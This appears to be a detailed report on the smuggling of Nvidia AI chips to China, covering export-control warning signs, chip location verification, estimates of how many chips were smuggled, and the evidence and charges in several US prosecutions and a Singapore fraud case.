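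| The buyer is in a country for which the chips need a licence | A missing licence, more than a disguise | The seller has applied for one |
| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | Servers that will run somewhere else | The building is unfinished |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Remote use by Chinese companies | The provider doesn't collect that information |

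Several known networks fit the list in the BIS guidance. Fortune Global was a logistics company with no evident use for accelerators, and the Colorado exporter's address was a shared office. Officials could not verify the Singapore customer of ALX Solutions, a Californian firm. Hao Global was dormant until the month of its first purchase and would also have fitted, but it ordered from Lenovo before BIS published the guidance.

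These signs help a seller judge whether the named customer is real and will keep the hardware. Only the address match comes close to identifying a military buyer, because the Entity List includes military institutes. The other signs look the same whether the true buyer is a weapons laboratory or a games company.

BIS also recommends that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It says the customer should certify that the chips are not for military-intelligence or weapons uses, and the data centre should confirm in writing that it can run the servers. Ideally, the seller should also visit the site. BIS wants extra scrutiny of sites that can run 10 megawatts or more of such servers. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold is about 1,000 servers.

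All this is advice, but BIS adds that exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding information so that they won't need a licence. A seller who ignores an obvious warning sign therefore takes a legal risk.

### The dispute over OBON

US officials and Nvidia disagree about how the warning sign on data-centre capacity applies to OBON, the Bangkok company that press reports identify as Company-1 in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors did not name OBON in the indictment (Quartz, 2026).

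Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a new site of that size would have made the news.

A rough check supports the figure: $2.5 billion could buy nearly 8,900 H100 servers, which would draw about 90 megawatts before cooling. Prosecutors similarly alleged in the indictment that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying.

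Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan "in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America", not a red flag. A spokesperson added that a start-up can borrow against its servers and that having them helps it secure data-centre space.

Nvidia has a point, because new cloud companies do order hardware before their buildings are ready, and refusing all of them would favour the established ones. But a growth plan doesn't show where the servers already delivered are, and Company-1 had been buying for well over a year by the August 2025 audit. If prosecutors are right about the dummy servers, anyone who had tried to switch on a few machines would have found that they were fake.

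Nvidia was also one step removed from the sale, since Super Micro sold the servers and had its own compliance team. Grunewald made the same point about Lenovo, telling The Wire China that Nvidia could do "perfect due diligence" and still depend on the server builder's checks. Officials accuse Nvidia of not asking an obvious question, though nobody has accused it of abetting smuggling. For the later orders, the officials' case is stronger than Nvidia's.

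Regional import totals are weaker evidence. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, complains of never getting "a straight answer" about how so many chips could go to South-East Asia without serving customers in China. High imports could also reflect chip rentals to Chinese companies, which the export rules did not restrict until November 2026.

### Visits after delivery

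A visit should show whether the hardware is where the buyer said it would be, but the December 2025 visit to Company-1 allegedly failed because the group had prepared replicas with serial-number stickers.

Even an honest count of GPUs can be hard to interpret, as with the Singapore importer Megaspeed. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the remaining 50,000 may have been in storage or in transit. Jensen Huang later said that Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

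BIS has few people for such visits. In the early 2020s it had about a dozen export control officers abroad and completed somewhat more than a thousand checks a year on controlled goods of every kind. The Wire China reported that employees have been leaving steadily since the start of 2025. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress were forced out.

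*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Congress had approved an extra $44 million for BIS and new officers for Taiwan and Finland. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 financial year, which would double the export control workforce.

More staff would not fix every problem. According to a New York Times report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

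The licence requirement that began on 19 November lets officials examine many orders for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries before the goods leave. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expects smugglers to move on to countries such as Nepal or Bhutan. He argued in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the US government should at least see any order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is.

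### Location checks

A location check would replace some visits with a measurement. As Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

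maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would take at least about 38 milliseconds to respond.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objected that tracking is not feasible at scale, that smugglers can route location signals through proxies, and that honest firms would bear most of the cost. Proxies can fool software that merely reports an internet address, but they work poorly against checks that time the chip's response, because a relay adds delay and makes the chip look further away. To beat the timing test, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have a machine in Malaysia answer in its place.

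Hoefer's point about context is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same. A chip on an isolated network, which a military laboratory might well use, would not respond to a location check at all. If a chip declared for Malaysia did not respond, that would justify a visit but would not show where the chip had gone.

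The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without location checks BIS must choose between broad restrictions that drive buyers to Chinese chips and looser ones that smugglers exploit. Opponents fear that the checks themselves will drive buyers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that strict American rules on satellites in 1998 encouraged foreign makers to sell satellites without American parts. The article also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

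Nvidia has since weakened the feasibility objection by building a tracking product. Installing the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first, so a smuggler could decline, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia later reportedly required it of South-East Asian cloud providers that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia also plans to carry out inspections after delivery. None of this proves that the software would work against an owner determined to defeat it.

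Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), periodic audits at the buyer's site or timed signals could satisfy the bill's requirement, so it does not necessarily require a tracker in every chip. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the current bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill on 4 December, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

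### Estimates of the number smuggled

The best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024 comes from Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. According to Epoch AI, the central estimate was 140,000.

The method multiplies the number of sellers by how much each one sells. As a cross-check, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400, which implied about 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers may advertise the same goods, or a dealer may advertise goods it doesn't have.

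Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers smuggling up to the end of 2025. It is measured in H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one. Epoch AI's researchers combined two calculations to produce the estimate.

The diversion estimate is the total number of chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted for doubtful claims and scaled up for unnoticed cases. Its median is about 530,000. The resale estimate, which uses the CNAS approach with more recent figures, is about 700,000. The blended median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

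| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

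Estimates of how many chips are diverted depend most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, a detection rate of 80 per cent implies a total of 125,000, and 10 per cent implies a million. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

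The total also depends on two contested cases. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. The 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to Hsu's plea agreement, are less than 1 per cent. The evidence is enough to support a figure in the hundreds of thousands, though courts have tested very little of it.

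### Why charged cases are a poor sample

Prosecutors can charge only what investigators find, which depends on where they look. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that the Houston scheme stood out because it ran through the United States, where law enforcement is more active, and asked how many others like it there were. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most investigations take years, so the cases public in 2026 mostly reflect earlier methods. Penalty totals are skewed towards established companies. Of the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced in the year to May 2026, $347 million came from Applied Materials and Cadence, over chipmaking equipment and design technology.

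Large orders attract compliance reviews and site inspections, so the known cases skew towards them. This matters especially for military buyers, whose orders can be small. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s needed only two servers. They would draw about 20 kilowatts, one five-hundredth of the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny of a data centre.

Detected cases could misrepresent the share of covert purchases that serve defence-linked buyers. Suppose there were 1,000 covert purchases, 100 of them for defence-linked buyers. If investigators caught a quarter of the civilian purchases and one in twenty of the military ones, they would have 225 civilian cases and 5 military ones, and the military share would look like 2 per cent instead of 10. If intelligence agencies watched military institutes closely, the error could run the other way. Nobody knows either detection rate.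 Even the five military cases might look civilian in court, because prosecutors can win by proving the destination without naming the user.

The estimates of scale don't solve this problem because they cover how many chips were involved, not who used them. Epoch AI's range spans more than a million chips, while the published PLA requests with a stated purpose are for dozens. Military demand could be many times larger than those requests suggest without noticeably changing the total.

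## What evidence do prosecutors use against procurement agents?

Prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, including what the defendant knew, whereas a seller can refuse an order simply because it looks odd. By mid-November 2026 US authorities had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments.

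The public knows most of the prosecutors' evidence only from complaints and indictments. An agent who swears a complaint has to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. In the Houston affidavit, Fox states that it does not contain everything the agent knows.

### The usual charges

Prosecutors often bring several charges over the same shipments. They charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, the Los Angeles Times reported.

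| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control offence (Export Control Reform Act) | The defendant wilfully exported goods without a required licence, or tried or agreed to do so | 20 years |
| Smuggling out of the United States (Title 18, section 554) | The defendant knowingly exported goods contrary to US law, or bought, sold, hid or moved them beforehand, knowing that someone meant to export them illegally | 10 years |
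| False export information (Title 13, section 305) | The defendant knowingly filed false or misleading export data, or knowingly failed to file | 5 years |
| Money laundering (Title 18, section 1956) | In the form most relevant here, the defendant sent money into or out of the country to promote a listed crime, such as smuggling | 20 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (Title 18, section 371) | Two or more people agreed to obstruct a government function by deceit, and one of them acted on the agreement | 5 years |
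| Obstruction (several statutes) | The defendant intended to impede an investigation or court case, for example by falsifying records | Up to 20 years |

Conspiracy charges are useful because investigators often stop the goods before they leave. The crime is the agreement, so prosecutors don't have to show that anything reached China. Benlin Yuan allegedly joined the Houston network on 21 May 2025, eight days after investigators had removed the hardware from the New Jersey warehouse. That timing is no defence in itself. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police had already seized a lorryload of drugs when two men came to collect the lorry, and the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not end just because the government has made it impossible to carry out.

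The smuggling offence covers people who handle goods before export, such as warehouse crews. Its text requires a defendant to act "fraudulently or knowingly", while the export-control offence requires wilfulness.

One form of money laundering covers legally earned money as well as the proceeds of crime, so it can apply when someone wires a Chinese customer's legitimate earnings to the United States to pay for smuggling. Prosecutors can therefore use the same bank transfers as evidence of the export scheme and as the basis for a separate charge. They still have to prove that the defendant meant the money to promote the smuggling, so a bookkeeper who processed the transfers without knowing about the plan would not be guilty.

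Prosecutors can charge people who try to cover up their actions from investigators with obstruction and conspiracy to defraud the government. These charges are often easier to prove than the export, because the cover-up happens in front of American officials. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea in the Super Micro case covers both. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the export conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years, and the smuggling and fraud conspiracies up to 5 years each.

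### Proving wilfulness

A defendant acts wilfully if they know that what they are doing is unlawful, even if they don't know which law they are breaking. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, and appeals courts have applied it to export cases. An agent can therefore be guilty without knowing about control number 3A090.

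Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew both that the hardware was going to China and that sending it there was illegal. A trader who openly shipped old A100s to Shenzhen, believing that the controls covered only newer chips, would have broken the rules but not committed this crime. The Commerce Department could still fine the trader, because its civil penalties do not depend on knowledge.

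Few defendants state their knowledge as plainly as Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly did in the Georgia case. According to Fortune (2026), Zheng wrote of an "embargo" violation when telling a partner to remove references to China from a message. If genuine, the instruction is evidence that Zheng knew both where the chips were going and that the plan was illegal.

Prosecutors usually ask a jury to infer from conduct that the defendant knew a shipment was illegal. For example, people who believe a shipment is lawful have little reason to invent a brand name for it. Prosecutors also use warnings, such as a seller's reminder about the China rules or a certificate that the defendant signed. Some circumstances, such as when a firm entered the trade, are much weaker evidence. A firm that started just after the October 2022 controls may have wanted to profit from them, but ChatGPT came out the next month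 and attracted many new firms to the same business.

Yuan's messages could help both the prosecution and the defence. When a contact asked that the inspectors not mention China, Yuan answered "Alright", which suggests that Yuan knew China was a problem. After agents openly detained the goods on 28 May, Yuan asked colleagues what to tell the authorities and added in brackets that the answer should be "based on the facts". A defence lawyer is likely to quote that message to the jury as evidence that Yuan wanted to answer honestly.

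The evidence about the 85 A100s in the office of Yuan's company is similarly ambiguous. A member of the network told an employee there, who was secretly helping investigators, to cut off the Nvidia labels and put on new ones. A colleague told the employee that "Manager Yuan does not want that done" because there could be problems. The employee removed Nvidia's labels but attached no false ones, which the employee understood to be Yuan's compromise. Yuan may have refused to deceive customs, or may have wanted to avoid a label that would look suspicious.

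The events after 28 May help the prosecution most. Yuan knew by then that the authorities had detained one load of GPUs for the Hong Kong company, but the second load still left Yuan's office on 2 June. The cover-story document that Yuan received also contained a question about whether "the path of transaction we designed" would break US export rules, and a real purchase would not need a designed path. But Yuan did not write the document, and the question could support a claim that the group wanted to comply.

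A defendant who avoided learning the facts can also be guilty. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to ask is not enough. When colleagues wanted to store a friend's goods away from "large and open public warehouses", Yuan replied, "GPU Servers? Storing for how long?" The reply suggests that Yuan recognised the kind of goods, but Yuan does not ask who would use them in the affidavit's messages.

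### Eight kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Knowledge, agreement and who gave instructions | Translation and missing context can change the meaning, and prosecutors must tie each account to a person |
| Payments from someone who is not the named customer | Someone else stood behind the order | Parent companies and lenders also pay other firms' bills |
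| Export declarations | What the exporter or its agent told the government | A forwarder may have copied false details in good faith |
| Failed visits after delivery | The hardware is not where the paperwork put it | A visit does not show where the hardware went or who moved it |
| Seized goods and serial numbers | What the goods are and who first sold them | New labels hide the model, and private resales break the trail |
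| Video | Who was present and what they did | Pictures rarely show what people knew |
| Undercover agents | What suspects said and did before a witness | The defence may claim entrapment |
| Cooperating witnesses | How the scheme worked and what the messages meant | Witnesses may hope for a reward or a lighter sentence |

Prosecutors need to combine several kinds of evidence because each leaves part of the case unproven. In the Lui indictment, the purchase order and packing list for the 27 H100 servers are consistent with a lawful sale to a customer in Kuala Lumpur. Only the later email to a Malaysian official, which placed all 27 in China, contradicts that account.

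Prosecutors in Houston can use documents and chat messages to make up for gaps in the physical evidence. They must prove that each item needed a licence, but false labels left agents unable to identify 23 of the baseboards they detained in New Jersey. The agents also could not classify 14 boxes of H200s without knowing the exact specifications. However, Yuan's inspectors carried an inventory identical to a file that a member of the network had posted in Yuan's group chat.

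| Network's inventory | What agents found |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified baseboards |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes of ten H200s |
| 2 servers and 29 motherboards | 31 Super Micro servers |

The quantities match on every line, so the 23 unidentified baseboards are probably also A100s, which need a licence for export to China. Fox does not make this comparison in the affidavit, but a prosecutor could. The match also shows that the chat messages described real goods, which would make it harder for a defendant to dismiss them as idle talk.

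Export declarations need corroborating evidence. The New York shipping company that declared the disguised goods as adapters also left the control number field blank, which Fox calls a concealment tactic. Exporters of genuine adapters often have no control number to enter, so the blank field is weak evidence until prosecutors prove what was in the boxes. The company's employees told investigators that someone in Hong Kong had directed the shipments, and prosecutors would have to show who knew that the description was false.

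The undercover operation produced the most vivid evidence in the case, including a $1 million payment, but it also lets the defence argue entrapment. Entrapment requires that the government induced the crime and that the defendant was not already inclined to commit it. The argument is weak for the people who ran the network, because the network had bought the chips and begun relabelling them before the undercover agent arrived. Yuan's argument is slightly better, because the alleged request for help came only after agents had taken the goods, but that request came from members of the network rather than the government.

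The employee who informed on Yuan has no criminal record and, according to Fox, is not helping in return for money or leniency. But the employee is applying for permanent residence in the United States, which a defence lawyer can suggest is a motive. The labels that the employee removed and gave to agents are physical evidence that does not depend on anyone's motives.

Sun may be a more important witness. Sun's plea agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026, so they can call Sun to testify against Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Liaw's lawyers can tell a jury that Sun, who is still awaiting sentence, has a strong incentive to please the prosecutors.

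### The ALX Solutions case

A Los Angeles case shows how much investigators can learn from ordinary business records. In August 2025 agents arrested Shiwei Yang, and Chuan Geng surrendered. Both were 28 and ran ALX Solutions in El Monte, California. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, prosecutors accused them of wilfully exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs to China without a licence from October 2022 to July 2025.

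Prosecutors start with export records, which show that ALX sent a shipment in December 2024, and at least 20 before it, to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. These companies probably took delivery for someone else. The records do not identify the recipient, and a lawful buyer in Singapore might also use a forwarder.

An invoice for $28.4 million listed a customer in Singapore, but officials could not find the customer there. H100 servers cost about $281,000 each in the Lui case, so $28.4 million would buy about 100 of them. A company with that much hardware should be easy to find. The failure to find it is good evidence that the invoice was false, but it doesn't show where the goods went.

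The payments ALX received point to buyers in China. It received no money from the companies it said it was exporting to, but it received numerous payments from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a mainland company in January 2024.

The best innocent explanation is that a Chinese parent company was paying for servers that its subsidiary in Singapore would use. For shipments after November 2023, that wouldn't be a sufficient defence, because the headquarters rule also requires a licence to ship to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Geng and Yang would then have to argue that they didn't know about the rule or who owned the customer.

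Prosecutors also say that ALX misdescribed the GPUs in the December 2024 shipment, which needed a licence for export to China. A false label is more closely tied to the defendants' own conduct than a payment sent by someone else, but on its own it could be a clerical mistake.

Agents searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones in the week before the department announced the arrests. Prosecutors say they found messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US export laws. If the messages are explicit about this, they prove the destination and both defendants' knowledge, which the shipping and bank records can only suggest.

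Agents sensibly left the search until last, after using export filings, business records and websites to work out where to look without alerting the suspects. The case would be much weaker without the phones, because prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness mainly from the false paperwork and the source of the money. They would probably still have enough to put before a jury.

Neither defendant had entered a plea when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrests. A magistrate judge had set bail at $250,000 for Geng and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang. The announcement, last updated in November 2025, gives no later outcome. EconoTimes mentions guilty pleas and judgments across five cases but does not say which defendants were involved, so Geng and Yang are best treated as accused, not convicted. The department did not identify any Chinese user of the chips.

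### The order for White House records

Prosecutors must give the defence any evidence the government holds that could help clear the defendant or reduce the sentence. In June 2026, that duty threatened to end the Houston prosecution.

President Trump announced the new H200 policy on 8 December 2025, hours after the Justice Department announced the charges. Lawyers for one of the two men awaiting trial argued that records of Trump's talks with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), Senior Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors in early June to hand over unpublished presidential material on the policy. Hoyt had indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case.

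Hoyt reasoned that the president and the Justice Department both belong to the branch of government that prosecutes. Prosecutors therefore had to examine the president's statements, "published or unpublished", for any policy that affected enforcement of the export laws, even "tangentially". This went further than the defence had asked, since its lawyers had argued only that Trump controls the department so closely that the White House had become part of the prosecution.

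The Justice Department replied that the communications were privileged. It also argued that nobody had a licence for these exports when the alleged scheme took place in 2025, whatever the president decided later. Late on 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin, Hoyt withdrew the demand. Bloomberg Law reported that the reversal was one paragraph at the end of an order postponing the trial. In it, Hoyt accepted that prosecutors had met their disclosure duties without the White House records.

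The reversal was probably right. Wilfulness depends on what the defendants believed at the time, and private White House discussions they knew nothing about could not have shaped their beliefs. The policy that followed still required a licence and gave no retrospective permission.

The policy change could still influence a jury, which may wonder why the government wants to imprison people for selling a chip that it later agreed to let Nvidia sell. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages" about the importance of the controls. Liz Cannon, who once supervised such cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the rules had not changed in 2025. Cannon also thought the narrower defence argument could return in other cases, because the administration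 has so publicly directed the department.

### Evidence that judges exclude

Judges can also stop prosecutors from using evidence that investigators obtained improperly. EconoTimes reports that a judge in one of five chip prosecutions excluded "key evidence", but does not identify the case or the evidence, or explain why it was excluded.

The ruling probably came in one of the five cases other than Georgia, judging by the number of defendants. The six prosecutions described so far have exactly 17 defendants: four each in Houston and Tampa, counting Hsu's company, three each in the Super Micro and Georgia cases, Geng and Yang in Los Angeles, and Lui. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five cases, which fits the same list without Georgia. The ruling matters more if the judge excluded a phone, which might contain most of the proof of wilfulness, than if the judge excluded evidence of something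 prosecutors could prove in another way.

In another technology case, prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies. FBI agents questioned Ding for three hours in the back of an unmarked vehicle after serving a search warrant. MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria found the agents had violated the Miranda rules, which require police to warn suspects in custody of their right to silence and to a lawyer. Chhabria excluded Ding's statements but allowed evidence from Ding's phone and computers, because Ding had given up the passwords voluntarily.

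In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial. Judge Chhabria later threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He left the seven theft convictions in place.

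Chip prosecutions could probably survive a similar mistake in an interview, because they rely more on messages and shipping records than on confessions. In Houston, Engineer-1, one of the men who relabelled the GPUs, spoke to agents after a Miranda warning and again with a lawyer present, so those interviews look difficult to challenge. Police generally need a warrant to search a phone. An unlawful search would do more damage than a flawed interview, because a judge may exclude the messages and other evidence that investigators found through them.

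Courts do not readily exclude such material. In July 2026 a New York judge refused to suppress four laptops and two recordings in the long-running prosecution of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Huawei Loses Bid To Block Laptop Evidence In NY RICO Case*).

### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore took a different legal route in February 2025, when its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Prosecutors later told the court the case involved about $390 million of transactions. K. Shanmugam, then law and home affairs minister, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

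That uncertainty would be a serious gap under American export law, but fraud by false representation under Singapore's Penal Code is complete when someone dishonestly makes the false statement. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the supplier lost money. They need the certificate or email in which the defendant named the end user, and evidence that the statement was false and made dishonestly. The suppliers have the documents and can give evidence in Singapore.

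Charging fraud also fits Singapore's policy. The government has said that it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export restrictions, but it has its own interest in punishing people who use Singapore companies to deceive suppliers. A fraud charge can also make it easier to extradite a suspect who flees, because extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Nearly every country punishes fraud, but few punish the unlicensed re-export of an American chip.

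A fraud case provides less evidence of the harm that export controls are meant to prevent. A conviction would establish that a defendant lied to a supplier but might not establish whether the servers reached China or who used them. A fraud case would also be harder to bring when the supplier's own staff took part. If the allegations about Liaw are true, a defendant who lied to Super Micro could argue that one of its directors already knew the truth.

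American prosecutors could use the federal wire fraud statute in a similar way. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of contractors who lied to win public work, even though the customer received the work it paid for. By the same reasoning, an agent who pays Super Micro the full price could commit fraud by lying about the end user, if the lie mattered to the sale. In the chip cases, prosecutors have preferred export charges, which carry the same 20-year maximum as ordinary wire fraud and address the harm directly.

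### Defendants and witnesses abroad

Many of the people who know most about these networks are outside the United States. Ruei-Tsang Chang, the former Super Micro manager, lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. Federal courts cannot begin a trial without the defendant, so the charges will remain pending until Chang appears voluntarily or travels to a country that will extradite. An indictment stops the five-year limit on bringing charges, so prosecutors can wait.

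Prosecutors can use an absent conspirator's messages against a defendant. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. The federal rules allow a statement by a member of the same conspiracy if the person made it during the conspiracy and to advance it. The prosecution must first persuade the judge that the conspiracy probably existed and that both the writer and the defendant belonged to it. The instructions Yuan received from people in China should qualify if prosecutors can prove who wrote them. The originals are in Mandarin, so lawyers may also dispute the translations.

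The email in the Lui case is more vulnerable to challenge. Lui's lawyers could argue that the exception does not apply, because admitting to a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to China does not obviously advance a smuggling plot. If the judge agreed, prosecutors would need the email's writer to testify or would have to prove in some other way that the servers reached China. American courts can order US citizens and residents abroad to return and give evidence, but have no such power over a Malaysian or Chinese witness.

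Other governments can prosecute people whom the United States cannot reach. In the Keelung case, Taiwan's prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 B300 servers entered China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* values those 74 at about $40 million. Taiwanese investigators can search local offices and question local employees, which American agents could do only with Taiwan's help. China has no similar reason to help, because the trade is legal there.

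Cooperation between governments does not guarantee a prosecution. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of the Singapore importer Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. When the Commerce and Justice Departments published this timeline on 16 November 2026, they announced no charges against Megaspeed.

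## How can a purchase be tied to a military or a foreign state?

American prosecutors have rarely said who in China would use a smuggled AI chip. According to the US Department of Justice, Alan Hao Hsu's crimes in the Houston case were smuggling and unlawful export. He could commit both without knowing who would use the chips. In the Super Micro case, an FBI official quoted by the Justice Department referred only to "Chinese customers". Because the destination control covers every buyer in China, prosecutors don't have to prove who the user was.

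Some indictments mention the military only as background. In the Tampa indictment, a general allegation about weapons design explains why the United States controls the chips. Fortune reported that this extends to weapons of mass destruction. The allegation is not part of the offence, so a jury could convict all four defendants without deciding who received the 400 A100s.

Prosecutors may also have reasons not to mention a military user they know of. If they learned of the user from intercepted communications, the evidence may be classified. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve a summary in place of the original. But if the judge decides the defence needs the original and the government refuses to release it, the judge can dismiss the charges. Defence lawyers can also object that mentioning weapons would prejudice jurors against a trader who knew nothing about them.

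### Greg Lui and the Chinese government

The Los Angeles case against Greg Lui is the exception, because officials have said publicly that the buyer was the Chinese state. A grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. He allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through his company, Earthmade Computer (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

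Lui pleaded not guilty on 5 October, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*. Prosecutors wanted him held until trial, but the judge granted bail of about $1.5 million, secured by three properties. Lui's lawyer said Lui had known since 2025 that investigators were looking at an associate in New York, and had not fled. Lui ran a hot-pot restaurant before he founded Earthmade in 2021.

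The claim that Lui sold to the Chinese government is less well supported than the headline figure. In the Justice Department's release, it comes from Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, who said Lui had allegedly sold "the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. Bill Essayli, whose office must prove the case in court, said in the same release only that the servers went to China. The Los Angeles Times, however, attributes the claim to the indictment.

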